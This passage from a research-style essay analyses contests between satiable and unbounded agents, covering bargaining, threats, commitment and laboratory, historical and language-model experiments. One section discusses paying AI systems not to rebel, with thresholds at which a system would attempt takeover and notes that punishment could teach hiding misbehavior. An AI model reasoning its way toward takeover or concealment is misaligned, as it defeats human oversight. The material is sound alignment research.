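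The station could again try to avoid a fight by sharing. Splitting the ten units evenly would leave it with five, and splitting those evenly would leave it with 2.5. After four such demands it would have about 0.6. If the station expects the demands to continue, and a fight would settle the matter for good, it does better to fight at the first demand. The two sides then waste five units between them because the maximizer cannot credibly promise to stop.

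The first deal can still be worth making. The station ends up with 2.5 instead of the 0.08 it would expect from fighting over the whole stock, and the maximizer ends up with 92.5 instead of 82.6.

A division is more durable if the station can defend what it keeps. Ten idle units are enough to deter an attack on a prize that the maximizer values at ten, while protecting the whole stock would take 100. The station could also bargain for units to use in its defense. The maximizer would give up as many as 17 units rather than fight in the lottery contest. If the station turned seven of them into defenses, an attack on the other ten would be worth only about 0.3 to the maximizer.

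A bounded agent that expects renewed demands may therefore ask for more than its goal requires. The maximizer might mistake this for a larger need, or fear that the station will use the extra units to attack.

Growth makes commitment harder. Fearon argues that a weakening state starts a preventive war because its rival cannot promise not to exploit its future strength, not because of the change in strength as such. If attack improved by 5% a year, as in the earlier example, twenty idle units guarding the station's ten would deter an attack for only about fourteen years. A station that expects to weaken has a reason to fight early if it is strong now, but not if it would lose today, as in the basic running example.

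Keeping the peace may also use up resources. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, lists these costs of peace as a separate reason why rational sides fight. In the lottery case, the maximizer gains 7.4 units by ceding ten units instead of fighting. If the deal required it to spend one unit a year on guards, that gain would disappear after about seven years.

### Threats and rivals that like to fight

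A side can sometimes get a better deal by threatening to make the other's fallback worse. Suppose the station cannot run without ten particular units. An attack on them would be worth only 0.08 to the maximizer, but the station would expect 82.6 from that fight and 100 from being left alone, so it would give up some fuel to avoid the attack. If it could hand over other fuel instead of those ten units, the Nash solution would give the maximizer 8.7 units, about a hundred times what it would gain by attacking.

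*Convergence and Compromise* warns that threats could undo much of the benefit of trade. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. Even if nobody carries out such a threat, the people who care most may lose much of what they own. An agent with one urgent need is vulnerable in the same way, because its rival knows what to threaten.

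A satiable agent can also threaten to destroy its surplus, since it would lose nothing by doing so. A station that holds the whole stock could announce that it will burn ninety units if the talks fail, leaving only ten to fight over. The maximizer's fallback would drop from 82.6 to 2.5, and the Nash solution would give the station everything it needs.

Neither kind of threat works well on a rival that doesn't mind conflict. Fearon argues that fighting is wasteful, except for states that enjoy it "as a consumption good." The locust-like agents discussed earlier are close to this exception. If effort reduces such an agent's payoff by only half as much, as in the earlier example, it expects 90.7 from the lottery contest, slightly more than the 90 it would keep after ceding ten units. The Nash solution then gives the station only 4.7 units. If the agent likes fighting at least as much as any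 other use of its resources, it will not give up anything to avoid a fight.

### Proposals to pay AI systems for cooperating

Some AI safety researchers want to use satiable preferences to make deals with AI systems. In these proposals, the other party is a human developer instead of a maximizer. The developer wants the system to do useful work without seizing control, and can shut the system down if it catches a rebellion in time.

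Forethought's paper on risk-averse AIs considers a system with the exponential utility function and $a = 0.01$ per dollar. The system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning practically everything and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developer will pay what it promises. Since the utility function has a ceiling of 1, rebelling is worth about 0.5. An offer of $x$ dollars is better if

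$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5, \qquad x > 100 \ln 51 \approx 393.$$

The system would therefore prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. As a wage, that is roughly ten cents a day. If the system put the chance of payment at 90%, about $81 would be enough. With $a = 0.000001$, the offer at 51% would have to be about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks a developer could still afford for a very capable system.

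A system with a linear utility function would want more than half the universe even if it were certain to receive it. If it had a 51% chance of receiving its share, it would want about 98%. Forethought points out that such a large offer would be dangerous to honor and hard to believe.

Forethought's general condition is that the system must consider payment more likely than a successful rebellion. The same comparison applies to a bounded agent deciding whether to trust a maximizer. In the basic lottery contest, the bounded agent expects only 0.08 from fighting, so it should accept a promise of ten units even if the maximizer has just a 1% chance of keeping it. With 50 idle units, the bounded agent would win a fight 71% of the time, so it should accept only if it thinks the maximizer is more than 71% likely to keep its word.

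This condition also limits Forethought's proposal. A system almost sure it would win has no reason to accept a less certain payment, so Forethought aims to make deals with earlier systems that might fail. A system can also be too risk-averse. With a much larger $a$, it might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394.

Redwood Research makes a similar case for meeting preferences that take few resources to satisfy. For example, a system might want a high score on each task, without caring whether the score affects the version the developer later uses. The developer could give it that score unless the system was caught undermining human control. Punishing the system each time it misbehaves could teach it to hide its misbehavior better.

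Suppose the developer gives the system 99% of what it could get from its easily satisfied preferences, and the system is 60% sure the developer will keep doing so. By Redwood Research's reasoning, the system should try to take over only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 59%. The organization notes limits to this reasoning besides the danger from vastly more powerful systems mentioned earlier. The system may have ambitious preferences that this arrangement does not satisfy, it may overestimate its chances, or it may work less hard once it has what it wants.

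Alexa Pan's *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) adds obstacles on the human side. A single company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future resources. If capabilities advance quickly, there may be little time between systems that developers can control without a deal and systems that no feasible deal would satisfy. A system that wants very little may take a better offer from someone else. Forethought replies that a risk-averse system cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks a developer is 51% likely to pay a promised $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to keep its promise, it will refuse the outsider's offer, even if that offer is the universe.

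### Whether an AI system would keep its promises

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, consider a deal in which humans let a young AI system grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise to use a good part of the universe's resources for humanity's benefit. They think people should refuse, because the system would probably not value keeping promises for its own sake, and nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. They compare this to the treaties that European colonizers made with Native American tribes and broke when the tribes could no longer resist.

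A system might sincerely intend to keep the promise and still break it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the mature system would be like an adult who does not feel bound by a promise made at age four. Humans can't examine a young system to work out what it will decide later, so they can't tell whether a sincere promise will last. If the system supplied tools for checking, humans would have no way to know whether the tools worked.

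Forethought's proposal avoids part of this objection because humans pay the system as they go, instead of giving up control first and waiting for their reward. The system only has to prefer the next payment to an attempted rebellion, which depends on its estimate of its own chances rather than on its honor. A system that grows more powerful may eventually become more confident of winning than of being paid, and Forethought agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that payment would not restrain it from then on. They differ more on how much humans can gain before that point. Forethought hopes that paid systems would help to align their successors, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behavior in weaker systems to break down as they become superintelligent.

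The objection is weaker when both parties are advanced AI systems, as the bounded agent and the maximizer may be. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could hold each other to a deal by reading each other's minds. Their institute studied simple programs that can read each other's code. One, called FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. Two superintelligences might also build a third that both trust, and hand it power in small steps until it can carry out the deal.

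These methods would help the power station only if its control system could understand the maximizer well enough to check its commitments. A simple controller facing a superintelligent maximizer would be in much the same position as the humans, and would do better to rely on defenses than on the maximizer's promises.

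## Testing the prediction against observed contests

When rivals are unequal, the models predict that the side with the lower valuation will cut back or concede, and that both sides will spend the calculated amounts, such as 8.26 and 0.83 units in the lottery version of the running example. Experiments can test these two predictions separately. Laboratory evidence supports the first better than the second, because people commonly spend more than the equilibrium amounts.

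### Unequal rivals in the laboratory

In a typical contest experiment, each subject receives tokens, decides how many to spend on a chance of winning a prize, and keeps the rest. The experimenter can make the sides unequal by giving them different prizes or different costs of effort. Only the ratio of prize to cost affects behavior, so either method tests the same theory. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reviews this work, including experiments on unequal players, risk and private information.

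Anderson and Stafford (2003) varied the players' costs, the number of rivals and whether entry required a fee. Fonseca (2009) compared equal with unequal players, when they moved at the same time and when they moved in turn. In both studies, inequality generally reduced spending, as the theory predicts, but players still spent more than the equilibrium amount.

A fall in total spending does not by itself show that the weaker side conceded. If one of the two maximizers in the running example became a bounded agent, in theory its own effort would fall from 25 to 0.83 units and its rival's from 25 to 8.26. Total effort could therefore fall a long way even if only the stronger player cut its effort. A proper test needs separate figures for each side's effort.

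How much people overspend depends on the kind of contest.

| Contest | Spending compared with the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Lottery contest | Usually higher |
| All-pay auction with three or more players | Usually higher |
| All-pay auction with two players | Not consistently higher |
| War of attrition | Lower, in an experiment by Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2010) |

Davis and Reilly (1998) found overspending in all-pay auctions with several players. Some of their contests included a buyer who stood to lose from the sellers' monopoly, like the consumer organization that lobbies against producers in Baye and colleagues' example. Potters and colleagues (1998) and Ernst and Thöni (2013) did not find the usual overspending in two-player contests. This is encouraging for the running example, which also has two players. But *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes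 the wider literature on all-pay auctions as showing overspending among both equal and unequal bidders.

Average effort can also be close to the prediction when individual choices are not. In theory, two equal rivals in an all-pay auction should be equally likely to choose any amount up to the value of the prize, but Ernst and Thöni found bids bunched at the low and high ends. Efforts in lottery contests are also more spread out than they would be in equilibrium. A modeller who correctly predicts a bounded agent's average effort may therefore still be wrong about how often it fights and how hard.

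People may also fail to back down when a rival spends heavily. In the lottery version of the running example, a bounded agent should concede if its rival spends 10 units or more. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) compared what contestants spent with the best response to their rivals' actual spending. When a rival's effort was so high that the best response was close to zero, contestants spent far more. They came closer to the best response when the rival's effort was in the equilibrium range of 13 to 15 units. Some of the gap may come from wrong guesses about the rival's effort rather than a refusal to concede, and the contestants belonged to teams that could also cheat.

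### Why people overspend, and whether an AI system would

Overspending affects whether the bounded agent should compete, as well as the accuracy of the forecast. If both sides spent 50% more than in the lottery equilibrium, the bounded agent would still win one time in eleven, but it would spend 1.24 units for expected winnings of 0.91 and would do better to concede. If the maximizer alone overspent by more than 21%, its effort would exceed 10 units and a rational bounded agent would drop out. A modeller therefore needs to know whether the causes of human overspending would also affect an AI system.

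One common explanation is that people enjoy winning. If winning brings each side an extra benefit worth 10 units of effort, the valuations become 110 and 20 instead of 100 and 10. In the lottery contest, the maximizer's effort rises by 73%, to 14.3 units, while the bounded agent's more than triples, to 2.6. A taste for winning raises the weaker side's effort proportionally more, and it could make people with little to gain look more determined than their prize justifies. An AI system would share this motive only if its training had made winning attractive in itself. That is possible for a system trained on competitive games, but it does not follow from having either a satiable or an unbounded goal.

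Mistakes are another explanation. Effort cannot fall below zero, so a player that should spend almost nothing can make large mistakes only by overspending. Suppose each side spends its equilibrium amount nine times out of ten and otherwise picks a random amount from its budget. If neither side adjusts to the other's mistakes, the average efforts in the lottery contest are as follows.

| Mistakes and budgets | Bounded agent's average effort | Maximizer's average effort |
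|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.83 | 8.26 |
| Mistakes, with a budget of 10 units each | 1.24 | 7.94 |
| Mistakes, with a budget of 100 units each | 5.74 | 12.4 |

With the larger budget, the same error rate multiplies the bounded agent's average spending by seven. An experiment could therefore show the bounded agent overspending substantially even if most of its decisions matched the theory.

This explanation could apply to AI systems. Shah and colleagues ran auctions among agents based on GPT-4 and read the plans the agents wrote before bidding. One agent planned to bid 65% of its valuation and occasionally add random bids so that rivals could not predict it. The researchers suggest that the agents also bid randomly to gather information. Such bids would raise a weak agent's average effort much as mistakes do.

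Some people also care about how they do relative to their rivals, and will pay to leave a rival worse off. A maximizer that counts only its own resources does not, but it might still want to weaken a rival it expects to meet again. The power station could have the same reason to make an attacker use up its weapons. In either case, the extra spending serves the agent's goal, so the modeller should include the later contests in the valuation.

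People may also misjudge their chances, for example by treating a one-in-eleven chance as better than it is. A system that can calculate the odds has less reason to make this mistake, although it may still be wrong about what its rival will spend. According to Shah and colleagues, people who dislike risk tend to bid less in all-pay auctions, though still more than the equilibrium bid. A bounded agent with diminishing returns would also dislike risk, which makes it more likely to concede.

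### Whether the poorer side fights harder

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested whether poorer combatants fight relatively harder, as the paradox of power predicts. In 24 experiments, 279 subjects had to divide their resources between producing and fighting. The results supported the theory.

Durham and colleagues' experiment is evidence that people fight more when they give up less by fighting. It provides little evidence about satiation, because a subject who starts with few tokens wants more of them just as a rich subject does. The poor subjects also had little to spend, whereas a satiated agent may own a great deal and have no use for it outside the contest.

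Other experiments have varied how much subjects can spend. Subjects with a high enough budget fought less intensely, possibly because extra wealth reduced the benefit of winning. That would be a form of satiation, but it is surprising at laboratory stakes, where even the largest budget is a small part of what a person owns. Subjects may treat the money in the experiment as separate from the rest of their wealth. If they could keep what they did not spend, their reserves were still useful to them, and the result does not contradict the prediction that an agent with useless reserves will spend them on defense.

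People with few resources may also give up some contests to fight others. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, point to an experiment by Avrahami and Kareev (2009) on Colonel Blotto games, in which players with smaller budgets tended to concentrate on some battlefields and leave others empty. An observer who watched only one battlefield might see a complete surrender or a fierce defense and misjudge how much the player wanted to win.

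### Animals that fight over food and territory

Animal contests provide evidence on satiable needs, because hunger and the need for shelter can be met. Arnott and Elwood (2008) reviewed the research in *Information gathering and decision making about resource value in animal contests*. Animals generally fight harder or longer when a resource is worth more to them, either because the resource is better or because they need it more. A hungry animal, for example, often fights longer over food than a well-fed one.

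This fits the idea that how much an agent values something depends on how much of its need it has already met. The well-fed animal is like the power station with plenty of fuel, which has little reason to fight for a surplus. The hungry animal is like the station defending units it cannot run without.

Hunger makes food worth more, but a starving animal also has less energy, so each minute of fighting may do it more harm. If the value of the food and the harm from each minute of fighting both double, the theory predicts no change in behavior. An experiment in which a very hungry animal gives up early would therefore not show that animals ignore the value of food.

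Territory owners may win most of their fights because they value the territory more, because they know its quality while intruders have to guess, or because they are better fighters, which could have helped them get good territory. Researchers can separate these explanations by matching rivals for size and changing only how hungry they are or what they have learned about the resource.

Even the best-controlled of these tests compares one satiable animal with another. Although it can show that the needier animal persists longer, it cannot show how a satisfied animal would respond to a rival that is never satisfied.

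### Wars that the stronger state lost

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) argues that a powerful state may lose to a much weaker opponent because the two have different stakes. The weaker side cannot invade, so the war is limited for the powerful state, whose government also has to justify it to the public. The weaker side may be fighting for its survival. Mack's cases include the American war in Vietnam and the French war in Algeria.

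The weak side resembles a power station in the running example, defending units it cannot run without. It values the prize at 100, and its rival values it at 10. The main selection arguments for the war of attrition then predict that the stronger state will leave, even if it has far more soldiers and money.

Later statistical work shows that stakes are only part of the explanation. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. The stronger side won about 71% of them, but the weaker side did better over time and won 55% of those fought after 1950. Mack's account suggests that weakness nearly always raises the stakes. If so, high stakes alone cannot explain why weaker sides lost most of these wars, or why they lost less often later.

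Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is strategy. When both sides used the same general approach, such as conventional armies on an open battlefield, the stronger side won about 76% of the time. When the approaches differed, as when guerrillas faced a conventional army, it won only about 37% of the time. In other words, the contest success function matters. Guerrilla warfare keeps a superior army from turning its larger effort into a quick victory, and it can replace a single decisive battle with a war of attrition. A weak side that can choose its strategy may pick one that suits it, so its determination could also help explain why the strategies differed.

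The outcome also depends on the stronger side's aim. Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) found that powerful states were more likely to fail when they needed the opponent to change its behavior than when they could achieve their aim by force alone. An army can seize land without its opponent's consent, but governing a hostile population requires some cooperation. A maximizer that wants the station's fuel only has to take it. The history of failed occupations may therefore make the station's prospects look better than they are.

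Two further problems make it hard to test the role of stakes with historical wars. First, historians rarely have a measure of what each side stood to gain that is independent of how the war went. If they infer that the side that persisted cared more, no outcome can contradict the theory. Second, a weak state with little to lose may concede before any fighting starts, so it never enters the data on wars. The weak states that do fight will then look unusually determined, and their record will understate how often agents with modest stakes give way.

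### Language models in contests

Researchers have also begun to test language models in strategic games, but few of the games are contests with unequal stakes. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) examined 15 studies that compared language models with people and found none on lottery-type contests or all-pay auctions. Shah and colleagues included an all-pay auction in their study, but they compared their results with earlier human experiments instead of running their own human group.

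In that auction, three GPT-4 agents received instructions to maximize long-run profit. In each round, each agent learned its valuation, which was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 99, and then made a sealed bid. The researchers ran five experiments of 15 rounds each, for a total of 225 bids.

The theoretical bid for an agent with valuation $v$ is

$$b = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{v^3}{99^2}.$$

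An agent that values the prize at $10 should bid about 7 cents, one that values it at $50 should bid $8.50, and one that values it at $99, $66. Bids did rise with valuations. Shah and colleagues obtained 0.66 on a statistic that would be 1 if a higher valuation always meant a higher bid and 0 if the two were unrelated. The agents also mostly avoided the worst kind of overspending, bidding less than their valuation 213 times, exactly their valuation ten times, and more than it twice.

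These results support the prediction that an agent with less to gain will spend less. They are a weaker test of the exact amounts predicted, because the bids varied widely and some agents bid low whatever their valuation. The valuations were also private and came from the same range, so no agent knew that it faced a rival with ten times as much to gain.

Teo argues that human deviations from the theory may not carry over to language models. The solutions to well-known games appear in textbooks and papers, so a model can reproduce them without doing the reasoning that people get wrong. In an unfamiliar game, the model would have to work out its own strategy and make different mistakes from people. If Teo is right, a model that plays a textbook lottery contest should spend close to the equilibrium amount, and human overspending would be a poor guide to its behavior.

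Shah and colleagues' results from other auctions count against the first part of this argument, at least for GPT-4. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to them. This is one of the best-known results in auction theory, yet the agents followed it only 22% of the time. They bid too little in 66% of cases, whereas people in an earlier experiment bid too much 67% of the time. So the models did differ from people, as Teo expects, but not because they reproduced the textbook answer. GPT-4 is an old model, and Teo also cites work from 2024 in which models with better reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game. But a contest between deployed AI systems would probably not resemble a textbook exercise.

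Dagaev and colleagues found a similar weakness in a Colonel Blotto tournament. Each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever sent more trips to a state won its vote. The researchers entered strategies from several popular models alongside 207 from people. People took all of the top ten places. They more often used moderately sophisticated rules, while the models tended to submit simple, stereotyped allocations. The entries date from late 2025, so newer models might do better. Both sides had equal budgets and prizes, so the tournament measured skill at dividing resources, not willingness to concede.

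Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied when models start a fight. Two or three agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. From best to worst, the outcomes for each agent were attacking alone, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 320 games, divided equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic and a Gemini model from Google.

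| Conditions | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful periods before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, known length of ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

The agents responded to the conditions broadly as theory predicts. When both know which period is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that period, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and so on to the start. Followed strictly, this reasoning implies an immediate attack. Every game of known length ended in an attack, but only after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods.

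Letting the agents exchange messages reduced the share of games with an attack by about a third, even though they could break any promise they made. This suggests that some models will hold back in response to non-binding messages, which is relevant to whether rivals can make a deal. But all the agents had the same payoffs, and attacking was a single choice that used up no resources, so the experiment cannot show which side would concede or how much it would spend.

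*MASS* (2026) measured spending on conflict in a simulated society of AI agents that could fight or cooperate over resources. Without a government, the agents put about 23% of their resources into conflict. Once leaders emerged, the share fell below 10%. The paper presents this as agreement with theory, but the theoretical range it gives for a society without a government is 30% to 45%. The agents therefore spent less on conflict than predicted, unlike human subjects in lottery contests, who overspend.

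The behavior closest to satiation appears in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). Agents searched a simulated landscape for energy and could attack one another or share. They could reproduce only while the population was below 60. Agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. Agents based on GPT-4o kept exploring even though they had enough.

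The study does not necessarily compare a bounded agent with a maximizer. Exploring is different from acquiring resources or fighting for them, and an agent might explore out of habit while placing no value on further energy. The study describes how each kind of agent behaved once it was well supplied, but not which would give way if the two wanted the same energy.

### Whether trained caution carries over to a contest

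Forethought's proposal to make AI systems risk-averse would make a maximizer more like a bounded agent. Predictions about contests then depend on whether the trained risk aversion holds when the stakes rise and the decision takes a new form.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the result depended on the method. Training on worked examples of cautious choices produced the 70% rate at astronomical stakes. Training the model to prefer good answers over bad ones produced 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran produced 39%. The effect also appeared in a smaller and a larger version of the model and in two other model families. They concluded that the caution carries over, but not consistently enough to serve as a reliable failsafe.

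A 70% rate of cautious choices is less reassuring for an agent that has many opportunities to fight. If its decisions were independent, it would choose cautiously ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. A real agent's decisions would probably not be independent, since a model that is cautious in one situation is likely to be cautious in similar ones. But the chance of at least one reckless choice would still grow with the number of opportunities.

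The form of the decision also matters. Zhang and colleagues' questions offered a short list of gambles with stated probabilities, but an agent in a contest has to decide how much to spend, and its chances depend on what a rival does. Dhoot and colleagues tested part of this difference by removing the list and letting models choose how to divide a budget. Models trained on the listed gambles often put the whole budget into the gamble, as if they were still choosing from a list. A model could therefore pass the usual test for diminishing returns and still spend its whole budget in a contest.

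For some models, training on a written description of a cautious character was more robust to changes in question format than other methods. Dhoot and colleagues changed the format in four ways, for instance by hiding the decision in a larger piece of work or having the model act through a software tool. On two Qwen models, the character training produced the intended choice an average of 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other methods. On two Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better. As a side effect, the character training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. In a war of attrition, an agent that cares less about the future may quit sooner, regardless of how much it values the prize.

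Models without special training have the opposite problem, because their caution can change with the stakes when nobody intended it to. Mikaelson and colleagues found that frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose, while two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. The researchers do not know why. The frontier models may have copied a human pattern from their training data, or later training may have taught them to be careful when a decision has large consequences. The explanation matters in a contest because a model that copies people might also copy their habit of overspending, while one that has learned general caution might concede too readily.

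### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to set an agent with a satiable goal against one with an unbounded goal in a contest for the same prize. The human experiments give both sides money, which people nearly always want more of. The language-model experiments give both sides the same payoffs, draw their valuations from the same range, or use agents whose goals nobody has measured.

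Existing games could be adapted to test the prediction. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) describes a war of attrition for language models, in which each player must continue or surrender as its costs mount, and includes a version in which the costs change during the game. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses a game in which players hold both industrial capacity and military power, and a player that loses all its industrial capacity is eliminated. In either game, a researcher could give one player a score that stops rising once its resources reach a target, and the other a score that rises with every additional unit.

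The most useful comparison would keep the two goals fixed and change only the prize. An agent with a real target should spend nothing to win a surplus, a little to win a stock that contains what it needs, and a lot to keep something it cannot function without. If it spent the same amount in all three cases, it would be following a general habit, such as caution or competitiveness, regardless of its goal. Repeating the test with resources the agent has no other use for would show whether it then spends more on defense.

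Writing a target into the instructions would test only whether a model can follow a goal it is given. To learn whether a model has a satiable goal of its own, researchers would have to train the preference first and then place the model in a contest unlike its training. They would also need to repeat the contest with much larger prizes, since Zhang et al. and Mikaelson et al. both found that behavior at low stakes does not reliably predict behavior at high stakes.
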